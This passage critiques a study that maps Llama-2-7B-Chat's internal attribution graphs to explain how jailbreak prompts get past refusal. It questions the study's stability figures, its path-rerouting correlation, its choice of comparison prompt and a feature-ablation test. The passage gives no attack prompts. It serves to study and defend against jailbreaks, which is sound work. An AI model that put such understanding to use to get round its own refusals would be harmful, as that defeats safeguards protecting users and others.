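Some researchers would replace token scores with a map of the model's internal computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* does this for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The map is a graph whose nodes are features similar to LOCA's concepts. Each edge's weight is the gradient between two features multiplied by the first feature's activation. The paper compares the graphs for an attack and a harmless prompt and reports, based on 10 pairs of prompts, that its estimates are 18 times more stable than those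 of gradient attribution.

| Method | Mean deviation | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 3.995 | 1.834 | 0.46 |
| Attribution graph | 0.217 | 0.073 | 0.34 |

The figure of 18 matches the ratio of the two means, 3.995 / 0.217 = 18.4. But a mean deviation measures how much an attack changes the result, not how stable the estimate is. The two rows also seem to use different scales. The label on the first row suggests a KL divergence, which has no upper limit, while the paper's measure of graph deviation runs from 0 to 1. If the divergence is in natural units, converting it to bits would raise the ratio from 18 to 27 without changing either method.

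The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, removes the effect of scale. The graph's relative spread is about a quarter smaller, but with 10 pairs this difference could easily be chance. Even relative spread doesn't really measure stability, because different attacks may change the model by different amounts. A proper test would hold the prompt fixed and vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the number of steps or the choice of filler. The paper cites *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for its gradient method but gives no baseline, path or number of steps, so it isn't clear that the comparison used IG.

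The study's main result, a correlation between attack success and "path rerouting", is also fragile. Path rerouting is the relative change in the weights of the 20 strongest routes through the graph. Across 30 pairs of prompts, the correlation was 0.46 (p = 0.010), but only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. When the researchers extended the graphs from the first 6 layers to the first 16, the correlation fell to 0.21 (p = 0.258). They attribute the drop to features that reproduce some of the added layers poorly, but their own figures show the same problem in two of the original six layers, where the features capture only 21% and 44% of the variation. On 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, path rerouting was exactly zero every time because the two graphs in each pair had no routes in common.

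The comparison prompt limits what the graphs can explain. They compare an attack with a harmless prompt, such as a question about cooking, rather than with the refused request. Some of the difference therefore comes from the harmful topic and would appear even if the model had refused.

The earlier finding that switching off the three most strongly activated features stopped none of the successful attacks should be read with the same caution. Those features made up only about 15% of the new activation, and the paper acknowledges that a strongly active feature may have little effect on the output. LOCA chooses changes by their estimated effect on the first token and still needs six to eight changes on its Llama model. Switching off three features chosen by activation strength was therefore a weak test of whether a few internal changes can restore refusal.
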